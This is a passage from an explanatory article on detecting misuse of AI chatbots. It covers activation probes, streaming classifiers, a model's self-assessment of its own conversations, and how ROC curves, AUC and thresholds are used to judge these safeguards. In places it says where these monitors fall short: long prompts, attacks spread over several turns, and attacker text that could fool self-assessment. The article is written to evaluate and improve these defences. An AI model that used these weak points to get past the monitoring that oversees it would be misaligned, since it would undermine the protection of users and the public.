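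The thresholds may therefore be part of the problem. A lower threshold for long prompts might let the attention probe catch many more attacks, and a higher one might stop MultiMax from flagging so much code. The figures above give only one operating point per probe, so they don't show whether a probe ranks long prompts badly or ranks them well but has the wrong threshold.

Training on long prompts largely solved the problem too, but it raised the cost 22-fold because the activations for so many million-token prompts do not fit in the memory of Google's chips. Rolling-mean probes came close to the same weighted error when trained only on short prompts. So did a probe that Google found with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs.

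The weighted error in the last column reflects Google's priorities. A false positive on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false positive on a hard negative. This weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but it also determines the ranking. The exponential moving average missed few long attacks but has the worst score in the table because it flagged so many harmless prompts.

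In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the rolling-means probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger 2.5 Pro had a lower weighted error than the probe. The probe missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, although it flagged fewer than half as many of the short hard negatives as Flash did. The researchers say in places that their probes outperform language models used as classifiers, but "comparable", which they use elsewhere, seems right. That is still impressive for a classifier that adds almost no compute.

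They trained each kind of probe 100 times from random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Picking the best starting weights typically reduced the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the mean probe to the best design reduced it by about 4.

### Training a probe to score a response as it arrives

Google's probes score a prompt once all of it is available. A probe on a streamed response must produce a score at every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. To handle this mismatch, Cunningham and colleagues changed both the scores and the loss when they trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.

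They smooth the logits by averaging them over the last 16 tokens:

zₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16

When the probe's scores are averaged over the last 16 tokens, one unusually high score moves the average by only a sixteenth of its value, and the average gets high only if several tokens in a row have high scores. In deployment, Anthropic uses an exponential moving average instead, because it requires storing one number between tokens rather than the last 16 scores.

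The new loss gives more weight to positions where the smoothed score is high. For a response of n tokens with label y:

loss = v₁₆ × BCE(y, σ(z₁₆)) + … + vₙ × BCE(y, σ(zₙ))

vₜ = e^(zₜ) / (e^(z₁₆) + … + e^(zₙ))

The weights v come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. The sum starts at token 16 because that is the first position with a full set of scores to average. A temperature setting controls how equal the weights are, and Anthropic used a temperature of 1, which gives the formula above.

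Two answers might both open by naming two cleaning products and the gas they give off, after which one continues with a warning and the other with instructions for making the gas. The answers have opposite labels, so if every position counts equally in training, the probe's best prediction for their shared opening is 0.5. This is a problem for a streaming classifier, which should not give a score of 0.5 to the opening of every sensible answer about bleach.

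Suppose the probe gives a smoothed score of −3 at three positions in the beginning of a harmful response and 3 at two positions in its instructions. With equal weights, the average loss is 1.85, and nearly all of it comes from the beginning. With softmax weights, the beginning gets less than 0.4% of the total weight and the loss drops to 0.06. The probe can therefore score the beginning as harmless while adding very little to the loss, as long as it gives the instructions a high score.

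The same weights also increase the loss from false alarms. If the warning scores −3 at four positions and 3 at one, its loss is 0.65 with equal weights and 3.0 with softmax weights. This fits how a service uses the scores, since one high score is enough to stop a response. Cunningham and colleagues point out that weighting positions by the size of the score, regardless of its sign, would not work, because a confident "harmless" early in the response would get as much weight as a confident "harmful" later on.

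Anthropic's loss lets the probe wait until harmful content appears, which is nearly the opposite of StreamGuard's forecasting. A probe that waits should flag fewer harmless responses, but it loses the chance to stop a harmful response early.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and counted the attacks that produced a harmful response without being flagged at any point.

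The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smaller of the two separate classifiers in Anthropic's cascade, and almost as well as the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve it.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of the design to see how much each contributes. The probe performed worst with neither smoothing nor softmax weights, better with either one, and best with both. Their best probe uses the activations from every layer, joined into one list, and versions with fewer layers consistently missed more attacks. Google's probes use a single middle layer, so they may improve with more layers, but the two companies' tests are too different for a direct comparison.

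The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Matching the flag rates on WildChat doesn't prevent this, probably because ordinary chat contains few questions about toxicology. The researchers also cut the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, far shorter than the prompts on which Google's probes performed so poorly.

### What a probe costs to run

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. They assume it has 46 layers with 4,096 activations per token in each. A linear probe on all of them does one multiplication and one addition per activation:

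2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A separate classifier used for comparison, based on Gemma 3 4B, has about 4 billion parameters. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so this classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token. On these figures, it needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

The assumed dimensions don't match the model, though. Google's published configuration for Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With those numbers the probe needs more operations:

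2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 operations per token

The separate classifier then needs about 12,000 times as much computation as the probe, rather than 21,000 times, which hardly affects the conclusion. For a conversation of 20,000 tokens, the probe would do about 13 billion operations, fewer than the separate classifier needs to read two tokens. Kramár and colleagues likewise report that their probes need less than one ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model classifier.

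Both estimates depend on the guarded model having already computed the activations. Building a probe requires access to those activations, so a business that uses Claude or Gemini through an API can't add its own. A probe's weights also fit only one model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used a probe on that model's own activations.

Some designs fall between a probe and a full classifier. In earlier research, Anthropic found that its best method for reusing the guarded model's computation added about as much compute as one extra layer, yet detected slightly more than a separate classifier that increased compute by about 25%. Anthropic advised testing such methods against attackers who adapt to them before relying on the result.

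Probes require little extra computation, so a service can run one on all its traffic and use a larger classifier only for suspicious cases. Google and Anthropic have both combined them this way.

### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

A probe outputs a number without explaining it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic uses to get a written assessment from the guarded model, Claude. After each of Claude's responses, the service adds a short instruction similar to "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also explains its assessment in one sentence.

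As with the exchange classifier's prompt caching, the model doesn't have to process the conversation again. The results of its earlier computation are still in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache, so it only has to process the instruction and generate the assessment.

Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali newspaper report on the method, gives Anthropic's figures of about ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% extra compute, compared with about 24% for the company's earlier safeguards. A one-sentence explanation would usually take more than ten tokens, so the figure is probably for a typical check with nothing to explain. Self-assessment uses much more compute than a probe, which writes no tokens, but much less than a separate classifier.

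Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5. At an FPR of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

The 78% and 94% are rates of agreement with the stronger classifier, and would be true positive rates only if its verdicts were always right. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which 900 are harmful, and misses another 300 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000, so the agreement rate is 78%. If those 780 include all 100 of the stronger classifier's false alarms, and self-assessment also misses the 300 that the stronger classifier missed, it has caught 680 of 1,200 harmful conversations, or 57%. If the 780 include none of the false alarms and self-assessment catches all 300, it has caught 1,080, or 90%.

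The FPR has a similar problem if the stronger classifier was also used to label conversations as benign. A harmful conversation that self-assessment flagged but the stronger classifier missed would then count as a false positive.

An FPR of 1% would be high for a safeguard that blocks answers, since a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms. But Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes self-assessment as passive monitoring, which marks conversations for later investigation while other safeguards stop harmful responses in real time. Users don't see the assessments. Anthropic has run self-assessment since June 2026, and it is available on every Claude model from Fable 5 onwards.

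Zhang and colleagues expect self-assessment to improve as models do, because the model that holds the conversation also judges it. This is an advantage over a small classifier, which can fall behind the model it guards. According to Prothom Alo, Anthropic also left examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data, and the method still caught 90% of them in testing. That suggests Claude can apply its general knowledge of harm to subjects that its training for this task did not cover.

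A prompt that fools the model once could fool it again, because the attacker's text is still in the conversation when Claude assesses it. That text could include a made-up justification or advice on how to rate the exchange. Judging a finished conversation is easier than deciding whether to help, and Claude can also consider its own response, so the assessment may well catch some attacks that fooled the model. But Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to evade it.

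The system may be most useful for finding patterns that nobody was looking for. Zhang and colleagues say it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Prothom Alo reports a case from August in which the system found more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse, connected to a single customer, and Anthropic informed law enforcement.

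## How a ROC curve is built and what its area means

Anthropic tested its probe at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and tested self-assessment at an FPR of 1%. Even if both tests had used the same conversations, the two detection rates couldn't show which method is better, because the second threshold allowed ten times as many false alarms. A ROC curve plots a classifier's TPR at every FPR, so two methods can be compared at the same FPR.

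The name ROC comes from signal detection theory. According to tutorial notes from the University of Bristol, the theory models how well a receiver can detect a signal in noise, and it treats hits and false alarms as separate measures. Medical researchers adopted the curve to evaluate diagnostic tests, with sick and healthy patients in place of harmful and benign texts, and much of the mathematics comes from their work.

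### A curve from nine prompts

In a made-up example, four harmful prompts have scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, and five benign prompts have scores of 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The benign prompt at 0.80 might be a toxicologist's question, and the harmful one at 0.40 might be a request hidden in a role-play.

To build the curve, start with a threshold above every score and lower it past one prompt at a time.

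| Threshold | Newly flagged prompt | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | harmful, 0.95 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.82 | harmful, 0.85 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | benign, 0.80 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.60 | harmful, 0.70 | 20% | 75% |
| 0.45 | benign, 0.50 | 40% | 75% |
| 0.35 | harmful, 0.40 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.25 | benign, 0.30 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.15 | benign, 0.20 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.05 | benign, 0.10 | 100% | 100% |

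With FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, these points form a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each harmful prompt moves the curve up by a quarter, and each benign prompt moves it right by a fifth. A perfect classifier scores every harmful prompt above every benign one, so its curve goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

The area under the staircase is a sum of three rectangles:

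AUC = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.85

Because the graph is one unit wide, the area under the curve equals the curve's average height, which is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%.

If a classifier's scores are unrelated to harm, it flags about the same share of harmful and benign texts at any threshold. Its curve runs along the diagonal, and its AUC is 0.5. A service that flags 30% of its traffic at random, without a classifier, also has a point on the diagonal, where the FPR and TPR are both 30%.

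A curve can also fall below the diagonal, when harmful texts tend to get lower scores than benign ones. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested several detectors that look for jailbreaks in the guarded model's internal computation. One of them, HiddenDetect, had an AUC of 0.09 on a Llama 3 model against jailbreaks that attach a specially built suffix to a request. Reversing the scores would raise that to 0.91, but it would also spoil the ranking for every kind of jailbreak the detector had ranked correctly.

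### The area as a share of pairs

AUC can also be interpreted without a graph, as the probability that a safeguard scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained the medical equivalent to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one.

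The nine prompts make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt. Two harmful prompts score above the benign prompt at 0.80, three score above the one at 0.50, and all four score above each of the other three benign prompts. That makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 17 pairs in the right order, and 17 / 20 = 0.85.

The two calculations always agree. Each benign prompt corresponds to a vertical strip of the graph, one-fifth wide, and the curve's height in that strip is the share of harmful prompts with higher scores. Cutting each strip into quarters divides the graph into 20 equal rectangles, one for each pair of a benign and a harmful prompt. The rectangles under the curve represent the pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher score.

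A harmful prompt and a benign prompt with the same score count as half a correct pair. Suppose the benign prompt at 0.80 had scored 0.70, the same as one of the harmful prompts. No threshold can separate the two, so the curve moves up and to the right in a single diagonal line, which cuts that pair's rectangle in half. The total becomes 17.5 correct pairs out of 20, so the AUC is 0.875.

Ties matter more when a classifier gives only a few distinct scores. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of the 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan, 310 were tied. Joining the few points with straight lines gave an AUC of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. A safeguard that outputs only labels has the same problem because it has a single operating point. The area under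 the two straight lines through that point is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, which adds no information beyond the two rates.

An AUC from a small test is also imprecise. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error, the typical size of the error due to which texts happened to be in the test. With A for the AUC, h harmful texts and b benign ones:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (h − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (b − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (h × b) )

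Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful texts both score higher than one random benign text. Q₂ is the probability that one random harmful text scores higher than two random benign ones. The standard error is 0.032 for the scans. For the nine prompts it is 0.13, so their AUC of 0.85 is a very rough estimate of how well the classifier would do on other prompts.

The pairwise meaning of the AUC is easy to explain but can mislead. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* notes critics' objection that doctors never see patients in pairs of one sick and one healthy person. A safeguard also has to judge one prompt at a time. The AUC doesn't give the share of correct decisions at any threshold, so an AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean that the classifier is right 95% of the time.

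### What the curve leaves out

The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order, such as applying a sigmoid to a probe's logits, leaves the curve unchanged. This makes it possible to compare a probe whose scores run from −20 to 20 with a language model that outputs probabilities.

It also means that the curve doesn't show which threshold produces which point. Suppose an update to the classifier replaces each of the nine scores with its square root. The order of the scores stays the same, so the curve and the AUC don't change. But a threshold of 0.6, which used to flag one of the five benign prompts, now flags two. A company that checked only the AUC after this update would not notice that its false alarms had doubled.

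The curve also does not depend on how common harmful texts are. Each rate is calculated from only the harmful texts or only the benign ones, so copying every benign text a thousand times would change neither rate. Researchers can therefore test a safeguard on a mix that is half harmful and half benign, for example, and still estimate rates that apply to traffic where harmful texts are rare.

A ROC curve does not show how precision drops when harmful prompts are rare. In the earlier test of 100 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% gave a precision of 90%. If only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the same point on the curve gives a precision below 1%.

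The curve does depend on which texts make up each group, and this can distort a comparison more than the other two problems. Adding five trivial benign prompts to the example, all scoring 0.05, creates 20 new pairs, all in the right order, so the AUC rises from 0.85 to 37 / 40, or 0.925. At a threshold of 0.6, the FPR drops from 20% to 10%. Both figures improve even though the classifier hasn't changed. An AUC for a safeguard therefore means little without a description of the benign texts, especially how many of them resemble harmful ones.

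### The curve for two normal distributions

A simple model shows roughly what a given AUC implies at a low FPR. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve shifted to the right by d. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* (Irwin and Hautus, 2015) describes this as perhaps the most common model of the ROC curve.

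Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. To get an FPR of α, set the threshold at the value z that a share α of benign scores exceeds. For an FPR of 1%, z is 2.33, and for 0.1% it is 3.09. Harmful scores have a mean of d, so the share of them above z is:

TPR = 1 − Φ(z − d) = Φ(d − z)

For the AUC, subtract a random benign score from a random harmful one. The difference also follows a normal distribution, with a mean of d. The two variances add up to 2, so the standard deviation is √2. The pair is in the right order when the difference is positive, which gives:

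AUC = Φ(d / √2)

An AUC of 0.95 requires a d of 1.645 × √2, or 2.33. The threshold for an FPR of 1% is also 2.33, which puts it in the middle of the harmful scores, so the classifier misses half of the harmful examples. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is Φ(2.33 − 3.09), or about 22%.

| AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
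| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

In this model, a small increase in AUC, from 0.95 to 0.99, multiplies the TPR at 0.1% FPR by about 2.6. Under the same model, catching 90% of harmful texts while flagging one benign text in a thousand requires an AUC of about 0.999.

Real scores rarely look like two bell curves. A language model used as a classifier may give most texts a probability close to 0 or 1. But the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so the bell-curve model can still apply if some order-preserving rescaling would make both groups normal with equal spread. Hanley and McNeil write that extensive data from medical imaging and perception experiments fit curves based on two normal distributions reasonably well. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* is more sceptical and calls the model theoretical, particularly for small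 samples.

The equal-spread model may be too optimistic for jailbreak detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues found several cases where the TPR at a low FPR was far below what it predicts from the AUC. The table is a rough guide to scale and can't replace measuring the TPR at the FPR in question.

### Equal areas with different left ends

Three classifiers can each put 17 of the 20 pairs in the right order and still catch very different numbers of harmful prompts when no false alarms are allowed. This table lists the prompts from the highest score to the lowest, with H for a harmful prompt and B for a benign one.

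| Order of scores | AUC | TPR with no benign prompt flagged |
|---|---|---|
| H B H H H B B B B | 0.85 | 25% |
| H H B H B H B B B | 0.85 | 50% |
| H H H B B B H B B | 0.85 | 75% |

In the first row, one benign prompt scores above three harmful ones, which causes all three mistakes. The three mistakes in the last row come from one harmful prompt that scores below three benign ones. AUC counts these mistakes equally, but a service that must avoid false alarms would much prefer the last classifier. It misses only one attack, while the first has to let three attacks through to avoid flagging one benign prompt.

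The same thing happens in the normal model if harmful scores have a different spread from benign ones. Let σ be the standard deviation of the harmful scores and keep the benign one at 1. In this notation, the general formulas in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* become:

TPR = Φ((d − z) / σ)

AUC = Φ(d / √(1 + σ²))

Choosing d to match each spread keeps the AUC at 0.95 throughout.

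| Harmful scores | d | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spread, σ = 2 | 3.68 | 62% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| Same spread, σ = 1 | 2.33 | 22% | 50% | 85% | 99% |
| Tightly bunched, σ = 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.6% | 16% | 87% | over 99.9% |

The three classifiers catch nearly the same share of harmful texts at a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%, but at 0.1% the first catches about a hundred times as many as the third. The third regains the lost area on the right of the graph, where the service would flag half of all innocent users.

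A mixed collection of harmful prompts, some blatant and others well disguised, is likely to have widely spread scores. Tightly bunched scores are more likely when the prompts resemble each other, such as when attackers produce them from a single template. These prompts may all look mildly suspicious, so they score higher than most benign prompts and the AUC is high. But if the threshold is slightly above their scores, the classifier misses nearly all of them, and lowering it slightly could catch nearly all of them.

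Whatever the shape of the score distributions, the AUC only loosely constrains the TPR at a low FPR. With an AUC of 0.95, the TPR at 1% FPR can be anything from 0% to about 96%. If the highest-scoring 1% of benign texts outscore every harmful text, the classifier catches no harmful texts at 1% FPR, but its AUC can still be as high as 0.99 if it ranks the remaining texts correctly.

### Why security researchers report low false positive rates

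*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued against AUC in a different area of security. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. The attacker's method gives each record a score, so it has a ROC curve like any other classifier. A true positive is a record that the attacker correctly identifies as training data.

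Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any given person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but attack A exposes some people with certainty, while attack B is practically useless. AUC doesn't show the danger of attack A either. Carlini and colleagues put its AUC at about 51%. If attack A ranks the known 0.1% first and everyone else at random, its AUC is even lower, at 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5, or just over 50%.

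They also tested a real attack, which assumes that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. On a standard image model, the attack was correct about 60% of the time when half the records were from the training data. Yet it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no training records. Of the 1% of records it rated most likely to be in the training data, only 48% were. It was good at recognising records that had not been in the training data, which is of little use to an attacker.

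Carlini and colleagues object to AUC because it averages the TPR over all FPRs with equal weight, including those at which nobody would use the classifier. Because a ROC curve never falls, FPRs above 50% always contribute at least half of the area. FPRs below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve.

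Only part of this argument applies to safeguards. A safeguard needs a low FPR because most of its traffic is benign and every false alarm inconveniences an innocent user, so the average TPR over all FPRs is just as irrelevant. But its TPR at a low FPR has to do more than beat chance. Although an attack that exposes one person in a thousand has already done harm, a safeguard is worthless if it catches only one harmful prompt in a thousand.

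Tehabsim and colleagues apply the argument to jailbreak detectors. They recommend reporting the TPR at a strict FPR, such as 1%, separately for each attack family, and keeping AUC as a supplementary measure of ranking. That seems right. AUC is still useful while a classifier is in development, since it uses every pair in the test and doesn't require choosing an FPR. But a company shouldn't use it to choose which of two safeguards to deploy, unless one curve is above the other at every FPR the company would accept.

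### Showing the left end of the curve

On an ordinary ROC graph ten centimetres wide, FPRs from 0 to 1% take up only the first millimetre, so two safeguards with very different TPRs in that range can look identical.

A logarithmic axis fixes this by giving each tenfold increase the same width. If the axis runs from 0.01% to 100%, the range from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up a quarter of it, as does the range from 10% to 100%. Carlini and colleagues recommend drawing the curve this way, and *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) considers it the best method for analysing attacks of the kind they studied.

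A ROC graph with a logarithmic FPR axis can't show an FPR of zero, and the area under the plotted line doesn't equal the AUC. Chance performance appears as a curve instead of a straight line unless the TPR axis is logarithmic too. The graph also makes it obvious when there are too few benign test texts. With 1,000 of them, the lowest FPR above zero is 0.1%, and a single text determines where the curve is at that point.

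Partial AUC sums up the left end in a number. It is the area under the curve from an FPR of zero up to a chosen limit β:

partial AUC = ∫₀^β TPR(x) dx

For the nine prompts and a limit of β = 20%, the TPR is 50% over the whole range, so the partial AUC is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing by β gives 0.5, the average TPR within the range. It follows from the definition in *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* that this average is also the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random benign text from the highest-scoring share β of benign texts. Here that share contains one prompt, the toxicologist's question, and two of the four harmful prompts score higher than it.

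Some researchers rescale the partial AUC so that, like the ordinary AUC, it equals 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for a useless one. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives the formula:

standardised partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (partial AUC − β²/2) / (β − β²/2))

For the nine prompts, the standardised area is ½ × (1 + 0.08 / 0.18), or 0.72, compared with 0.85 for the whole curve. Papers sometimes use the same name for the raw area, the average TPR and the standardised area, which in this example are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.72.

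*LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on another membership inference attack, mainly uses partial AUC and TPR at a low FPR, and reports the full AUC as a supplement. It argues that a partial area is more stable than a single point on the curve. But *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas can lack the statistical power to detect real differences, and that the result can depend heavily on the chosen range.

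Comparing performance at a single FPR instead of over a range can change the conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes an earlier analysis of how well one person read CT scans with and without the patient's history. The difference was statistically significant at an FPR of 10%, but not over the range from 0% to 10%.

For safeguards, TPR at a fixed FPR is usually a better main metric to report than partial AUC. A company that can tolerate an FPR of 0.1% wants to know the TPR at that rate, and a partial AUC would average it with the TPRs at lower FPRs, where the company has no reason to operate. Partial AUC is more helpful for researchers who don't know what FPR their readers can tolerate.

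### Precision-recall curves

Another graph shows what the ROC curve hides about rare harm. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR). If a share p of all texts is harmful, then:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

A classifier's precision depends on the share of texts that are harmful, but its ROC curve does not. At one threshold, the classifier from the normal model with an AUC of 0.95 has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1%. If half the texts are harmful, its precision at that threshold is 98%. In the Taiwanese data that Chu and colleagues put together for TWGuard, where 7.18% of the prompts are harmful, its precision would be about 79%. If one text in a thousand is harmful, precision falls to about 5%.

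Precision can go up or down as the threshold falls. With the nine prompts, it is 2 out of 3 just after the classifier flags the toxicologist's question, then rises to 3 out of 4 with the next harmful prompt. A common way to sum up the curve is average precision, which takes the precision at the point where the classifier reaches each harmful text and averages the results:

average precision = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/6) / 4 = 0.85

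The match with the AUC is a coincidence. If the test contained ten copies of every benign prompt, the AUC would stay at 0.85 but the average precision would drop to 0.60. A classifier with random scores gets an average precision of about p, so the baseline also changes from one test to another.

Researchers disagree about whether to prefer ROC or precision-recall graphs when harmful texts are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC graphs can mislead people in this situation because people misread specificity, the share of benign cases that a classifier leaves alone. Even at a specificity of 99%, the 1% of benign cases wrongly flagged can outnumber the true positives a hundred to one.

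McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally better than AUC for comparing models on imbalanced data, contrary to common belief. They also show that the area under the precision-recall curve can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more frequent. For example, if a safeguard test includes English and Zulu prompts, and a larger share of the English ones are harmful, a classifier that improves on English could get more credit than one that improves equally on Zulu.

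The two papers are compatible. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly address how people read a graph, and they are right that anyone planning to review flags by hand should look at precision. McDermott and colleagues address the use of one number to choose between models, and the area under the precision-recall curve has its own problems for that purpose.

Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR because nobody knows how common positives are in the real population. A safeguard's developers have the same problem, because they usually choose the harmful share of their test set themselves. A company that knows a safeguard's TPR and FPR can put its own estimate of p into the formula to calculate the precision to expect. If a paper reports only precision and recall, the company first has to find out what share of the test set was harmful.

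## How the threshold is chosen

Each point on a classifier's ROC curve corresponds to a threshold, and the company running the service has to pick one. It can limit the share of innocent users it wrongly flags, balance the false positive rate against the false negative rate, or estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does and weight them accordingly.

### Capping the false positive rate

The simplest rule starts from the FPR. The company decides what share of benign texts it is willing to flag. It then runs the classifier on a calibration set, a collection of benign texts kept for this purpose, and puts the threshold where that share scores higher. If α is the chosen FPR:

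threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the benign scores

The 0.999 quantile is the value that 99.9% of the scores do not exceed. When the scores of n benign texts are sorted from highest to lowest, the threshold is the score in position k + 1, where k = α × n and α is the target false positive rate (FPR). The classifier flags the k texts that score above the threshold. With 10,000 texts and an FPR of 0.1%, k is 10 and the threshold is the eleventh-highest score. If any of the top k texts tie with the threshold, the classifier flags fewer than k.

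Anthropic used this rule for most of the classifiers in its 2026 paper, with α at 0.1% and WildChat as the calibration set. The rule suits comparisons because every classifier flags the same share of ordinary conversations, so only the number of missed attacks differs. It also needs no harmful examples. Its drawback is that the threshold doesn't depend on how many attacks are caught, so it could catch 99% of them or 9%.

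Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of the lightweight first classifier in a cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal testing, and accepted whatever FPR resulted. A flag at this stage only sends the exchange to a second classifier, so a false alarm does little damage, while an attack that the first classifier misses gets no further check.

The calibration set may also contain harmful texts. WildChat contains real user conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues refer to a 0.1% "refusal rate" on it, which is more careful than calling it an FPR. Suppose 100,000 conversations include 40 real requests for help with weapons, and the classifier gives those 40 the highest scores. A limit of 0.1% allows 100 flags, so only 60 fall on harmless conversations. The true FPR is then 0.06%, and the threshold is higher than the company intended.

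The problem is much bigger for a classifier with a broader policy. *PGuard* describes a safeguard with 29 categories, including sexual content and abusive language. Its versions flagged between 7.0% and 9.6% of WildChat prompts, and the generative form of Qwen3Guard flagged 13%. Some of those flags were probably correct, even though *PGuard* lists WildChat as benign traffic. The same PGuard versions flagged under 0.6% of Alpaca, a set of instructions for training language models. A figure like "0.1% FPR" therefore means little without the calibration set and the classifier's policy.

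### Weighting the two error rates

A company that has both harmful and benign examples can choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the errors. Google set the thresholds of its Gemini probes with the same weighted error that it used to rank them, where the weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. The validation data that Kramár and colleagues list contains ordinary prompts and short attacks but no hard negatives, so the rule for the threshold comes down to minimising:

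weighted error = (50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate) / 55

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile under this rule if each extra percentage point of FPR cuts the miss rate by more than ten points. The weight on hard negatives doesn't affect the threshold, only the error that the researchers later calculate on the test data.

Google originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1. Kramár and colleagues changed it because the miss rates were extremely high, and they published both sets of results. These are the figures for the rolling-means probe:

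| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |

The threshold may not account for all of the change, because different weights could also have changed which of the 100 trained copies of the probe Google kept.

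Whether a probe outperforms a language model can depend on the weight given to misses, which the researchers chose by judgement. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower error than the probe when misses are weighted 5, but the probe has the lower error when they are weighted 1, at 0.88% compared with 1.32%. Flash returns a verdict and has no threshold to adjust, so its output was the same in both comparisons.

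Kramár and colleagues also tried a hard limit on the FPR but found its jumps confusing. Under a 0.1% limit, a probe with an FPR of 0.099% passes and one with 0.101% fails, although no user could tell them apart. A weighted sum changes smoothly, which helps researchers compare hundreds of trained probes. I think the hard limit is still the natural choice for a company that has promised its customers a maximum false alarm rate.

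### Putting a cost on each mistake

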